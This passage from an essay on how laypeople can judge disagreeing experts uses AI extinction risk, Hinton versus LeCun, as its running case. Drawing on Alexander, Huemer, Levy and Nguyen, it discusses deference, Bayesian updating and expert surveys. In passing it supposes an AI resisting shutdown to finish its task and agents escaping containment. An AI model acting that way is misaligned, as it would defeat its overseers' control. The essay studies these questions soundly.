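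| Premise of the sceptical case | Who can assess it now |
|---|---|
| Progress will be gradual and spread over many fields, so no system will suddenly pull far ahead. | Nobody yet. |
| Animals want to survive because evolution favoured it, so machines will want to only if people design them that way. | Someone with technical knowledge. |
| Engineers can make powerful AI safe with proper standards, as they did with aircraft. | Someone with technical knowledge for present systems, and nobody yet for much stronger ones. |
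| Superior intelligence does not by itself bring control over others. | A layperson, in part. |
| People will react to smaller disasters before a fatal one happens. | Nobody yet. |

The pharmacist can test some of the comparisons in this case. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. She can answer that people have a great deal of power over elephants. She can also see that aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and that nobody could study a catastrophe that killed everyone. As for self-preservation, a machine without a survival instinct might still resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task, but whether real systems behave like this is a technical question.

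A layperson can assess parts of each side's case, but she can't settle either, because both depend on whether engineers can control what AI systems aim at and on how capable those systems become.

### What a layperson may be missing

The cardiologist's opinion added nothing in the earlier example because he knew nothing relevant that the pharmacist had not read. Suppose instead that he often knows of later studies that overturned the evidence. Suppose also that, among claims that look well supported, he endorses 90% of the true ones but only 30% of the false ones. If the pharmacist is 89% confident in a claim after reading the evidence, and he then tells her he doesn't believe it, her confidence should fall to about 53%.

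A layperson weighing the arguments may find no good reply to a claim only because nobody has written one yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses the claim that AI would take off very fast once it reached a certain level. The arguments for this claim had large gaps in the early and mid-2000s, and when others later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of people became much more sympathetic to the slower view. A layperson in 2005 could have looked for a good reply, found none and become too confident in a fast take-off.

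Defenders of direct assessment can answer that laypeople should look for critics as well as advocates. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the standard argument and lists the holes she sees in it. But such lists are not always good. One reader called the counterarguments in the AI Impacts list consistently bad and offered others, including that present models already understand human motives well because they learn from human writing. Experts can miss arguments too. The 111 AI experts in the 2025 survey on disagreement over catastrophe varied in their familiarity with safety research.

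Judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion is harder still. *AI Might Kill Everyone*, by a blogger who claims not to know much about AI, calls the core argument "pretty straightforward" but puts the risk at only 1 or 2%. The blogger adds that the philosopher David Manley once gave a figure of about 30%, which didn't sound crazy either. Disagreements over each premise can compound into a gap this large. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about a 1% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each of them 80% gets about 33%. Few laypeople could say which of those estimates for the premises is nearer the truth.

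### What research on "doing your own research" has found

In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) examine the popular slogan that people should reach their own conclusions without relying on experts. The earliest use they found was by Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist. They argue that nobody can follow the slogan literally, because being good at research depends on teachers, tools and institutions, and that people without these make mistakes they can't see.

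In a 2018 study by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants acted as doctors, using imperfect information about symptoms to decide whether patients were ill. They began cautiously, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning called the "beginner's bubble". Further feedback usually restores some modesty, but people reading about AI risk get no such feedback. The study concerned repeated diagnoses, though, and weighing a written argument may be different.

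More effort doesn't always help laypeople reach the right answer. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Amateurs have since spent decades on supposed solutions, because the problem is easy to state and the proof is hard to understand. The question of whether a smarter machine would want power is also easy to state, so it may mislead laypeople in the same way.

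Studying the arguments can also make people less sure. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the risk from superintelligent AI, but it took him months and was much harder than he expected. He wrote up his views as an imaginary interview because an essay would have implied too much confidence.

Ballantyne and colleagues recommend "humble inquiry" rather than giving up research. This means asking whether one is competent to answer a question before trying, and deferring or getting training if not. Some writers are more cautious and advise laypeople not to be persuaded by arguments they cannot refute, a policy called epistemic learned helplessness.

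Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, thinks that investigating a question for oneself is dangerous for anyone outside a narrow specialism. An expert in one branch of neuroscience may be unable to assess claims in another. Laypeople who investigate for themselves may come to believe something false, and even if they reach the truth, they will have met objections they cannot answer. Levy therefore recommends "shallow research", which means reading reputable sources written for non-experts in order to decide whom to believe.

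Levy still sees value in deeper reading if the aim is understanding. In his example, a conspiracy theorist who studies the collapse of the World Trade Center may be able to explain the official account better than most people who accept it. He suggests that laypeople read like a pupil testing a known law of physics at school, who assumes she made a mistake if the experiment fails.

Levy aims this advice mainly at subjects that have an established expert view, and AI risk has none. He says shallow research can still work without a consensus if public sources report the range of reasonable opinion. On AI risk, that range is so wide that knowing it would barely help the pharmacist decide which experts to believe.

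### What partial assessment can still achieve

Direct assessment can narrow the dispute even if it can't settle it. Suppose the pharmacist accepts the two premises of the warning that she can judge, that companies are trying to build such systems and that power would help a system with the wrong goal. That leaves three premises. If we ignore other routes to catastrophe, an estimate of 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range, requires a chance of about 53% for each of the three. LeCun's 0.01% requires a little under 5% for each. Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 1,500, but they need to differ by a factor of only about 11 on each remaining premise.

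Neither man says he reached his figure this way, and the calculation assumes that each man gives all three premises the same probability. But it shows her that LeCun needs strong reasons to think each premise unlikely, or a nearly decisive reason against one of them, while Hinton needs reasons to think each is about as likely as not.

A layperson can also set some arguments aside. *Why They Disagree* records four speakers who describe machines turning hostile, as in the *Terminator* films. The standard warning does not depend on hostility, so doubting that machines will turn hostile is not a reason to doubt the warning. A commenter on *AI Might Kill Everyone* put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, partly because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. She can accept this as a starting point and still notice that no other mammal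 has tried to build something more intelligent than itself.

Some of the remaining premises also imply predictions that she can check later. Until then, she can ask why Hinton thinks engineers will fail to control what AI systems aim at, and why LeCun thinks they will succeed.

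## The view that laypeople should distrust their own reading of arguments

When the pharmacist hears Hinton's and LeCun's reasons, she may find each man convincing while she listens to him. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, describes a similar experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory about the ancient world, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been dumb enough to fall for the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted it. This went on for several more rounds.

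He got out of this by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky and had evidence that seemed just as strong, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At most one of these theories could be true, so he realized that false theories about ancient history regularly convinced him. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

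He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and applies it strictly. If someone insists on giving him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and then refuse to change his mind.

Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects. He thinks less educated people need to apply it far more widely, since any politician or crooked businessman could otherwise talk them into anything. But education doesn't always protect people. He speculates that some clever engineers have joined terrorist movements because they had never before encountered an argument they weren't skilled enough to judge, and so never learned to distrust one.

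### How far a convincing argument should move someone

Alexander says that ignoring such arguments is the correct Bayesian response, meaning the one that follows from the rules of probability. Suppose the pharmacist starts out 5% confident that AI will kill most people or permanently disempower humanity, then reads a warning and finds it convincing. Suppose a warning like this would convince her 90% of the time if its conclusion were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Her odds therefore rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, a credence of about 7%.

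The table shows how the result changes with her resistance to false arguments. In every row, a true argument convinces her 90% of the time.

| How often a false argument would convince her | Likelihood ratio | Her credence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 30% | 3 | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 32% |

The top row is Alexander's situation with Velikovsky, where feeling convinced was no evidence that the argument was right. In the other rows, a convincing argument should shift the reader's view at least a little. His strict version is therefore right only for someone with no ability to tell good arguments from bad ones in the field, and most people probably have a little.

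An unconvincing warning would change her credence more than a convincing one. On the 90% and 60% figures, a true argument fails to convince her 10% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, so an unconvincing warning would lower her credence from 5% to about 1.3%. If she finds a warning convincing and then finds the sceptical case convincing too, with the same ratio of 1.5 in the other direction, her credence returns to 5%. Reading more warnings wouldn't help much either if they all make the same argument.

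How much the pharmacist should distrust her own reading depends on how often false arguments convince her, which she has to estimate from experience. Polls taken before and after an audience hears the arguments, like those reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, can show how far the arguments move people, but not how far they would have moved people if they were false. Some critics think the warnings would be persuasive even if they were false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make their case with vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. The three have a stake, since by their own account their critics say that their work will destroy the world. Still, a parable is easy to follow whether or not its moral is true, so the pharmacist should give it less weight, and do the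 same with LeCun's comparison between AI and aircraft.

### Huemer's case for deferring to experts

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives similar advice for different reasons. *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (Huemer 2005) compares three strategies for an ordinary person facing a controversial issue. Credulity means finding out what most experts believe and believing it. Scepticism means suspending judgement immediately. Critical thinking means assessing the evidence and arguments oneself, giving no weight to who endorses them.

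He compares the choice to one between two measuring devices, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. Nobody who could use only one would choose the less accurate one, even if it were their own eyes. If experts agree about an issue, someone who thinks it through herself may come to agree with them and so gain nothing. If she ends up disagreeing, she is probably wrong, since they know more and have spent longer on it. If she can't decide, she has probably missed a true belief that she could have had by accepting their view.

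Huemer recommends suspending judgement when experts disagree. They have failed to settle the question despite having more knowledge and time than a layperson, which suggests that they are not reliable about it and that a layperson is unlikely to do better.

Huemer also imagines an undergraduate who has taken a course in critical thinking, studies the nature of morality as best he can, and concludes that moral claims don't state facts. A professor who has never studied the subject would hardly adopt this view on the student's word. But if the student's methods aren't reliable enough to convince the professor, it is hard to see why they should convince the student. Similarly, the pharmacist wouldn't change her estimate of AI risk because a colleague had spent a weekend reading about it and become alarmed, so she needs a reason to give her own weekend of reading more weight.

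An obvious compromise is for laypeople to weigh expert testimony alongside their own reasons, as Lackey's jurors do. Huemer replies that one layperson's impression should count for very little beside those of many experts, and that people tend to overweight their own impressions, so the small gain from including them isn't worth the risk. His reply is convincing when many experts are on one side, but weaker when they are divided, because even an impression given little weight can then determine which side the layperson favors.

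Huemer makes an exception for issues that would be easy to resolve with careful thought, but that experts haven't thought about carefully, perhaps because of bias. Laypeople could then do better than the experts, provided they have evidence that they are less biased. AI risk doesn't look like such an issue, because hardly anyone thinks it is easy to resolve.

Vaidya objects in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, when it also matters to the kind of thinker a person becomes. That may be a good reason for the pharmacist to read about AI, but it doesn't make her final estimate more accurate.

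### What to fall back on when experts disagree

Alexander could stop worrying about Velikovsky because archaeologists reject him. Alexander also praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until review bodies have assessed them, and the pharmacist probably treats new drugs this way already. No such body has settled the question of AI risk. If the pharmacist ignores the arguments because she can't judge them, she still needs a starting estimate, and the experts' estimates run from under 0.01% to 99.9%.

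She could start from the record of past alarms. According to algon33 in *The doomers were right*, LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that people also worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol. He says that anyone who cites past panics has to show that false alarms are more common than true warnings that people ignored, and he thinks almost nobody has done this. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but this shows only that experts sometimes wrongly call things impossible.

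In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as needless regulation. Only four met their definition of a false positive: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions prompted by saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

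These numbers make people who raise alarms look more reliable than they are. Hansen and Tickner count a false positive only if a government acted on the alarm, so they leave out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which the pharmacist knows to be a false alarm. They also require strong evidence that there was no danger. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria to call highly uncertain risks "real". The study still supports the modest point that many alarms critics dismissed turned out to be justified.

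None of this yields a probability of extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison chosen. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and by his account the new species wiped out the old one each time, which suggests a rate of about 100%. The list of inventions also could not include a fatal one, because nobody would be left to compile it.

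A layperson who distrusts her own reading of the arguments can start from the average expert estimate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey of AI researchers reports that the median answer to the questions about outcomes like extinction was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. Starting from 5% would be reasonable, though an average counts for less if many of the experts took their views from one another. Experts who gave 5% after studying the standard warning have already allowed for it, so she would be counting the same evidence twice if she raised their figure merely because the warning convinced her too.

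Another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It covers 4,260 researchers who answered in the summer of 2024. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

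The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks extinction 5% likely and a flood of fake news almost certain may well name the fake news. Taking the 3% to mean that 97% of researchers see no danger would be a mistake that Alexander warns about in another Astral Codex Ten post. In his example, the *New York Times* reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, which suggested that most opposed them. Only 19% were opposed, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

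A starting estimate of 5% is high enough to affect decisions. The pharmacist wouldn't hand over a remedy for a mild complaint if it had a one in twenty chance of killing the patient. A legislator who accepted 5% would have a strong case for safety rules, and raising the estimate to 7% would hardly change that case. So someone who distrusts every argument about AI and relies on the surveys instead ends up much closer to Hinton than to LeCun.

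Her remaining option is to suspend judgement, as Huemer and Anderson both advise when experts disagree. Alexander calls it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety, and he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this mistake. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that it distressed him to read about people arguing themselves into worry. He thinks such arguments persuade because it is easy to describe destruction but hard to describe how a changed world would function. He concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would take that as a reason to relax.

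Cowen may well be right about why stories of doom persuade people. If so, the pharmacist should assume that false warnings would often convince her. That is a reason to stay near her starting figure, but not to go below it.

### Whether the policy protects mistakes

Someone who starts at 0.01% and ignores arguments will stay there, and so will someone who starts at 90%. Alexander partly concedes this, noting that in some circles the claim that astrology *doesn't* work sounds weird. He replies that he falls back on the professors' opinion, not on his own earlier beliefs. That answers the objection for archaeology, but for AI risk it works only if people take their starting figure from a broad survey and not from the expert they like best.

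Carlsmith offers a test for people who dismiss the warnings. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. Otherwise her current estimate is too low, because a 50% chance of ending up at 2% or more already accounts for the whole 1%. Someone determined never to change her mind would pass easily, so she should ask what she would believe after seeing good evidence.

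Ignoring arguments would also mean ignoring true alarms. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander himself gives the example of doctors early in the Covid pandemic, who said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people before anyone had done the study. Anyone who waited for them to change their minds lost time.

Trusting experts can also lead laypeople to support a bad idea. A law student who commented on Alexander's original essay had been researching American eugenics, and found that almost everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. A layperson who refused to listen to arguments for such a strange and cruel practice would have been right, but one who ignored the arguments and deferred to prestigious people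 would have supported it.

Alexander answers that not everybody should adopt the policy. He thinks people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or believers in quack medicine, but he is glad they exist because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. They can then make the possibility well known enough for ordinary people to consider it. The warning about AI is arguably now that well known. Hinton and Bengio make it, and the median researcher in the 2023 survey took it seriously enough to answer 5%, so a layperson can no longer reject it simply for sounding weird.

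Alexander doesn't follow the policy himself on AI risk. In his 2023 reply to Cowen, he said he had thought about the question a lot and put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, well above the median researcher's figure. This is consistent with his essay, which restricts the policy to fields one knows little about, but it means he would not recommend his own estimate to the pharmacist.

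His advice to people new to the internet fits her situation better. He tells them to trust experts over their own judgement and, if they can't tell who the experts are, to trust professors at top universities, major newspapers, professional associations and the government. If an idea feels overwhelmingly convincing but looks from outside like a conspiracy theory, they should keep both facts in mind and needn't resolve the conflict at once. The pharmacist could similarly keep two figures, say 30% from her own reading of the arguments and 5% from the surveys, and use the second when she votes. Someone who doesn't already trust universities and newspapers would have no reason to take his advice.

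## The view that every test rests on prior trust

Some philosophers think every method a layperson could use to choose between experts has the same limit as Alexander's advice. In their view, each method requires the layperson to assume that some other source is reliable, so it can extend trust the layperson already has but cannot establish trust without it.

### The regress and the circle

Suppose the pharmacist looks for a meta-expert, someone who can judge whether Hinton or LeCun is the better guide to AI risk. The people who might qualify disagree as well: a safety researcher may recommend Hinton and an engineer LeCun. The pharmacist would then need someone who can judge meta-experts, and after that someone who can judge that person, which philosophers call a regress. Levy thinks people who disagree about which expert to trust are unlikely to agree about who can judge experts.

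Counting experts doesn't end the regress, because someone has to decide whom to count. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, a conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum, Habryka gives the example of religion. Theologians seem to have thought most about God, and most of them seem to think that God exists. Someone who doubts that this settles the matter may count philosophers instead. AI researchers unfamiliar with safety work tend to worry less about AI risk, so a layperson who decides whether to poll them also partly decides the result.

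The pharmacist would be reasoning in a circle if she tried to judge the two men by how often they are right, without asking anyone else. To know whether Hinton is usually right about AI risk, she would have to know the right answers, and then she wouldn't need him.

Grundmann avoids a similar circularity about who counts as an expert by trusting science until there is evidence that it has gone wrong. He suggests that journalists may help laypeople find such evidence, so someone who follows his advice relies on both scientists and journalists.

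### Levy's argument

Levy accepts Goldman's five criteria. He thinks that an expert who does better on them is more likely to be reliable, and that people already use them. But he denies that we can use them to show that one layperson has good grounds for her trust and another does not. Goldman hoped to show this in order to answer Hardwig, who called trust in experts blind.

Levy argues that applying the criteria to a lasting dispute takes expertise. For instance, agreement among scientists is good evidence only if they don't depend too heavily on one another. But all scientists depend on colleagues, and judging how much is too much takes knowledge of the field. Levy thinks lasting disputes are bound to be like this, because people would have stopped arguing if an easy test could have settled the matter.

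Levy then compares the layperson with an expert who passes judgment on someone else's subject, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. As Levy uses the term, trespassers judge the evidence for themselves instead of relying on specialists, as when a virologist decides whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Trespassers are usually unreliable even though they are accomplished researchers. A layperson who decides which of two rival specialists is more reliable is also judging matters outside her competence, and she has less training than the trespassers. Levy concludes that she should be suspicious of any verdict she reaches this way. He adds that she does less harm than a trespassing expert because fewer people will listen to her, but that this doesn't make her verdict any better founded.

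Even identifying a trespasser, an expert who makes claims outside their field, can take expertise. Brennan, a philosopher who has written on how laypeople choose experts, calls the physicist William Happer a trespasser for denying that people cause climate change. Levy points out that climate science draws on physics, so being a physicist doesn't settle whether Happer is an outsider. Trespassers are even harder to identify in AI risk, which draws on so many fields that either Hinton or LeCun could be accused of trespassing.

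The economist Noah Smith makes a related complaint in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. He asks why philosophers should own religion as a subject, and says readers told him that many religious studies scholars regard philosophers of religion as the trespassers. His complaint also weakens Levy's comparison. Trespassers do badly because the field's specialists know much more than they do. If no specialist has mastered the whole question of AI risk, the pharmacist is less disadvantaged there than in climate science, though she still knows less than Hinton or LeCun about most parts of the question.

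Levy says that laypeople who apply the criteria are really extending trust they already have. Two people who disagree about climate change might both check the credentials of the scientists they listen to. One respects credentials from leading universities and national academies, while the other respects credentials from institutions that climate sceptics trust. Both are following Goldman's advice, and neither has been careless. They reach opposite conclusions because they started out trusting different institutions, and checking more credentials would not resolve their disagreement.

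Levy concludes that the criteria help least when people have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong people, which is when the criteria are most needed. He advises people to "trust well". He admits that this advice may not be very useful but maintains that it is correct.

The AI dispute doesn't quite fit his pattern. In the climate dispute, a person who trusts universities and academies will end up with the view the evidence supports. The pharmacist trusts those institutions too, but they have honoured Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Her trust leads her both to the surveys of researchers, with their median of 5%, and to three laureates who contradict one another, so even someone who trusts well can be left without an answer.

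### Fields with no outside test

Levy's argument covers all persistent disputes. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks where the problem is worst. He calls a field obvious if it has a test whose result an average adult can understand. For example, anyone can test a supposed axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. Some tests cover a whole profession. Nguyen can barely understand what aeronautical engineers say, but planes rarely fall down, so he trusts the profession and the licences it issues.

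A field without such a test is subtle. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from machine-generated garbage. But laypeople can sometimes check a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and reactors and bombs work, so Nguyen has reason to trust particle physicists. He calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, and thinks morality and the arts are likely examples.

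On an island, people must choose advisers using the same judgement that they want the advisers to correct. Nguyen's example is an enraged racist who picks an even more fanatical racist as a moral guide and comes away more convinced. He calls this a runaway echo chamber. One person can create it alone by asking for advice conscientiously and in good faith. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2018), by contrast, uses "echo chamber" in the more familiar sense of a group that excludes and discredits outside voices.

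Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island. He describes an academic adviser who keeps raising new arguments that the student, after thinking them over, finds better than his own. This gives the student reason to think the adviser knows more, but only if the student's judgement was fairly good to begin with. Likewise, if the pharmacist finds after a month's thought that LeCun's replies keep improving on her own ideas, that finding is only as reliable as her judgement about AI.

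A layperson can't solve the problem by listening to everyone equally. Nguyen cites computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents let everybody influence them. The agents did well only when the more confident ones were also more often right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

Islands also make public disputes hard to settle. The philosopher Sarah McGrath observes that morality has no equivalent of an eye test to show whose moral judgment is good. Nguyen concludes that on any island, people with different outlooks will never agree on how to certify experts. If AI risk is an island, a legislator cannot appoint a panel whose authority both Hinton's admirers and LeCun's would accept.

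### Whether AI risk is such a field

Building AI systems is an obvious field. Levy says that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model works, but can easily see whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense.

Whether a far more capable system would take control from people is a subtle question, because nobody can yet observe such a system. The success of present AI doesn't provide the link that Nguyen describes. A working reactor is evidence for the physics behind it, because it would fail if that physics were badly wrong. Today's chatbots would answer questions just as well whether Hinton or LeCun was right about extinction, so their success doesn't support either view.

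Other parts of the dispute are linked to events people can observe. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI agents will pursue goals that nobody gave them and whether engineers can contain those agents, and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face bear on both questions. AI risk is therefore closer to what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field that outsiders could check in principle but seldom can in practice. His example, taken from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. The crash eventually tested the financiers' judgement in a way everyone could see. An AI catastrophe would test LeCun's judgement just as clearly, but too late to help anyone choose between the experts.

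A layperson could end up in a runaway echo chamber whichever view they start with. Someone who starts out thinking that talk of extinction is silly will find LeCun sensible, then trust the writers LeCun recommends, and someone who starts out frightened will do the same with Hinton. Both will find well-qualified people who confirm what they already thought.

### Guerrero and Brennan on what can be repaired

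Nguyen's problem arises even when every expert wants to help. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, considers cases in which laypeople have some reason to doubt this because the expert's interests differ from theirs. He thinks such cases are very common, and include patients dealing with doctors and voters dealing with politicians. He divides the layperson's problem into four questions:

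1. Is this person an expert in the field?
2. Is this person more of an expert than a rival?
3. Does this person believe what he or she is saying?
4. Is this particular statement likely to be true?

Evidence on one question may be useless on another. The Turing Award answers the first question for both Hinton and LeCun, at least on neural networks, but not the second. The pharmacist also has no obvious reason to doubt either man's sincerity, and so needs evidence mainly on the second and fourth questions.

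Guerrero argues that a layperson who simply believes an expert in these cases doesn't gain knowledge, even if the expert is right. She could easily have believed another expert who was wrong, so her belief is too lucky to count as knowledge. He compares relying on such testimony to relying on one's eyes in a fun house full of mirrors.

But Guerrero thinks institutions could improve the layperson's position. He proposes a public Database of Experts, run by a neutral body, that would record people's credentials, past successes and evidence of their honesty. The body could also choose a hundred experts at random and report the balance of their opinions, so that lawyers and journalists couldn't just pick those who suited them. Guerrero admits that someone would have to decide who qualifies, which brings back the regress. Still, reporters and critics can watch one body more easily than laypeople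 can investigate thousands of experts.

In a few cases, giving experts a personal stake in the outcome can make trust unnecessary. Guerrero recalls that the China Southern Airlines officials responsible for making its computers safe for the year 2000 were to be in the air when that year began, which gave them an excellent reason to do the job well. A similar arrangement wouldn't help with AI extinction, since Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk even though extinction would kill them both.

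Brennan is also cautious. He thinks laypeople would find Anderson's criteria much harder to use than she hopes, and those with mistaken opinions need them most but are least likely to use them correctly. He suggests that people examine themselves the way they examine experts. On the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, a website where scholars answer one another's papers, he called his optimism "reserved" and admitted that two critics were right to temper it further.

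The pharmacist can follow Brennan's suggestion without knowing anything about AI. She can ask herself whether she disliked technology companies before she read Hinton, or whether she has looked as hard for replies to him as for replies to LeCun. This won't show her who is right, but it may help her judge how far to discount her own impression.

### How strong the argument is

Goldman asked whether a layperson could justifiably give one expert somewhat more credence than another, and unreliable evidence may be enough for that. Suppose a criterion identifies the better expert 80% of the time when a specialist applies it. The pharmacist applies it correctly only 60% of the time and otherwise gets the result backwards. She will therefore identify the better expert 56% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.27. If she started with even odds, she should now be 56% confident. With three independent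 signs of this strength in total, she should be about 67% confident.

This reply works only if she reads the criterion better than chance. If one side is good at producing misleading signs, she might read it correctly only 40% of the time, and it would point her to the better expert only 44% of the time. Three signs would also help her little if she learned them all from one newspaper, since that newspaper could be wrong about all three. Levy's argument is therefore strongest where someone is working to deceive the public, as he says the "merchants of doubt" do about climate change, and weaker where both sides are sincere but hard to judge.

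A layperson can also check her sources against one another. She may trust a newspaper, a survey and her own reading for different reasons, and if two of them conflict, she learns that at least one is wrong, even if she can't tell which. She needs less trust in a speaker to believe a statement that goes against his own side, such as LeCun's acceptance that the Hugging Face break-in happened. These checks are less useful to someone whose sources all come from one camp, since those sources will agree whether or not they are right.

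The regress also ends at any claim that everybody can check. Anyone can see whether the axe hits the target, without help from a meta-expert. Levy accepts this, but says that such claims seldom remain in dispute. He is probably right about old controversies. The dispute over AI is newer, and some of the predictions can't be checked yet, so a decisive test may still come.

People can learn to trust experts from repeated results in much the same way. *The emergent basis of expert trust* studies how trust in experts might arise without background information, using simulated agents that learn from rewards. The pharmacist can get such feedback on experts' short-term claims about AI, but not on their claims about extinction.

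A more general objection is that Levy's argument proves too much. Jurors regularly choose between expert witnesses, and on his account they are trespassing. His own thesis is one side of a dispute among philosophers, so a non-philosopher would be trespassing if she decided that he had refuted Goldman. Levy's partial answer is that laypeople who trust the right sources can learn from them without being able to prove that the sources are right. But this doesn't help the pharmacist find out whether she is one of those people.

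### Levy's alternative

Levy thinks philosophers should stop looking for better advice for laypeople and instead help change the surroundings in which laypeople form their beliefs. He compares this to a problem in trade. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer judge sellers by personal reputation, so governments passed laws and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges. Buying from strangers became safer, even though buyers were no better at testing goods.

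He wants equivalents for information: reliable news sources that reach more people, real experts who are easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions that endorse well-tested claims. He admits that this could give governments or companies dangerous power over what people believe.

Most of this would not be enough for AI, because making real experts more prominent than charlatans would leave Hinton and LeCun equally prominent. Any body that promoted one over the other would be taking a side in the dispute it was supposed to help laypeople judge. It could do more good by making the disagreement easier to check, for example by publishing experts' dated predictions and later reporting which came true, and by polling random samples of researchers, as Guerrero suggests. Independent testers would also need access to the strongest systems companies have built, since laypeople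 otherwise depend on the companies' word.

Both camps would have to trust such a body, or at least accept its results, and Nguyen's argument suggests that this would be hard. They might still agree on how to score a prediction without agreeing on who is the better expert. Also, if Hinton is right that Congress may have only a year to act, a legislator can't wait a decade to see which predictions come true.

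### Where the four views can be tested

The four views differ partly over what counts as a good reason, which no survey or experiment can settle. But they also rest on different assumptions about how experts and laypeople behave. The table lists the main factual questions.

| Question | What a yes would support | What a no would support |
|---|---|---|
| Does the expert who answers objections better in a debate tend to be right? | Goldman's use of debates as indirect evidence | Distrust of arguments that merely sound convincing |
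| Did the experts on each side reach their views independently? | Relying on surveys of expert opinion | Giving less weight to numbers |
| Do money and status push one side more than the other? | Discounting that side's testimony | Setting interests aside and looking for other evidence |
| Do honest and careful researchers behave in ways laypeople can recognise? | Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility | Levy's claim that such tests take expertise |
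| Do people who forecast near events well also forecast distant ones well? | Using track records on AI risk | Treating AI risk as nearly an island |
| Do the two sides predict different things that laypeople can check soon? | The reply that the regress comes to an end | Relying on prior trust or suspending judgement |
| Do laypeople choose better experts when they look into the evidence themselves? | Weighing the arguments directly | Deferring to experts, or reforming institutions as Levy proposes |
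| Can a chatbot compare the two sides accurately? | A new source of help for laypeople | Levy's claim that people only extend trust, in this case to the chatbot's maker |

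## Whether winning a debate shows who is right

So far the pharmacist has encountered Hinton and LeCun only in separate interviews, where neither had to answer the other. Goldman notes that laypeople often encounter experts this way, through bare conclusions or shortened accounts in the popular press. In a public debate, she could hear each expert defend their own view and attack the other's, and look for what Goldman calls dialectical superiority.

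A layperson can score a debate on a sheet of paper with two columns. Each time one speaker makes a point, she notes whether the other replies to it. Suppose LeCun makes five points and Hinton replies to all of them, while Hinton makes five and LeCun replies to two. Hinton has the better record even if he mumbled and LeCun was charming, because she counts only replies.

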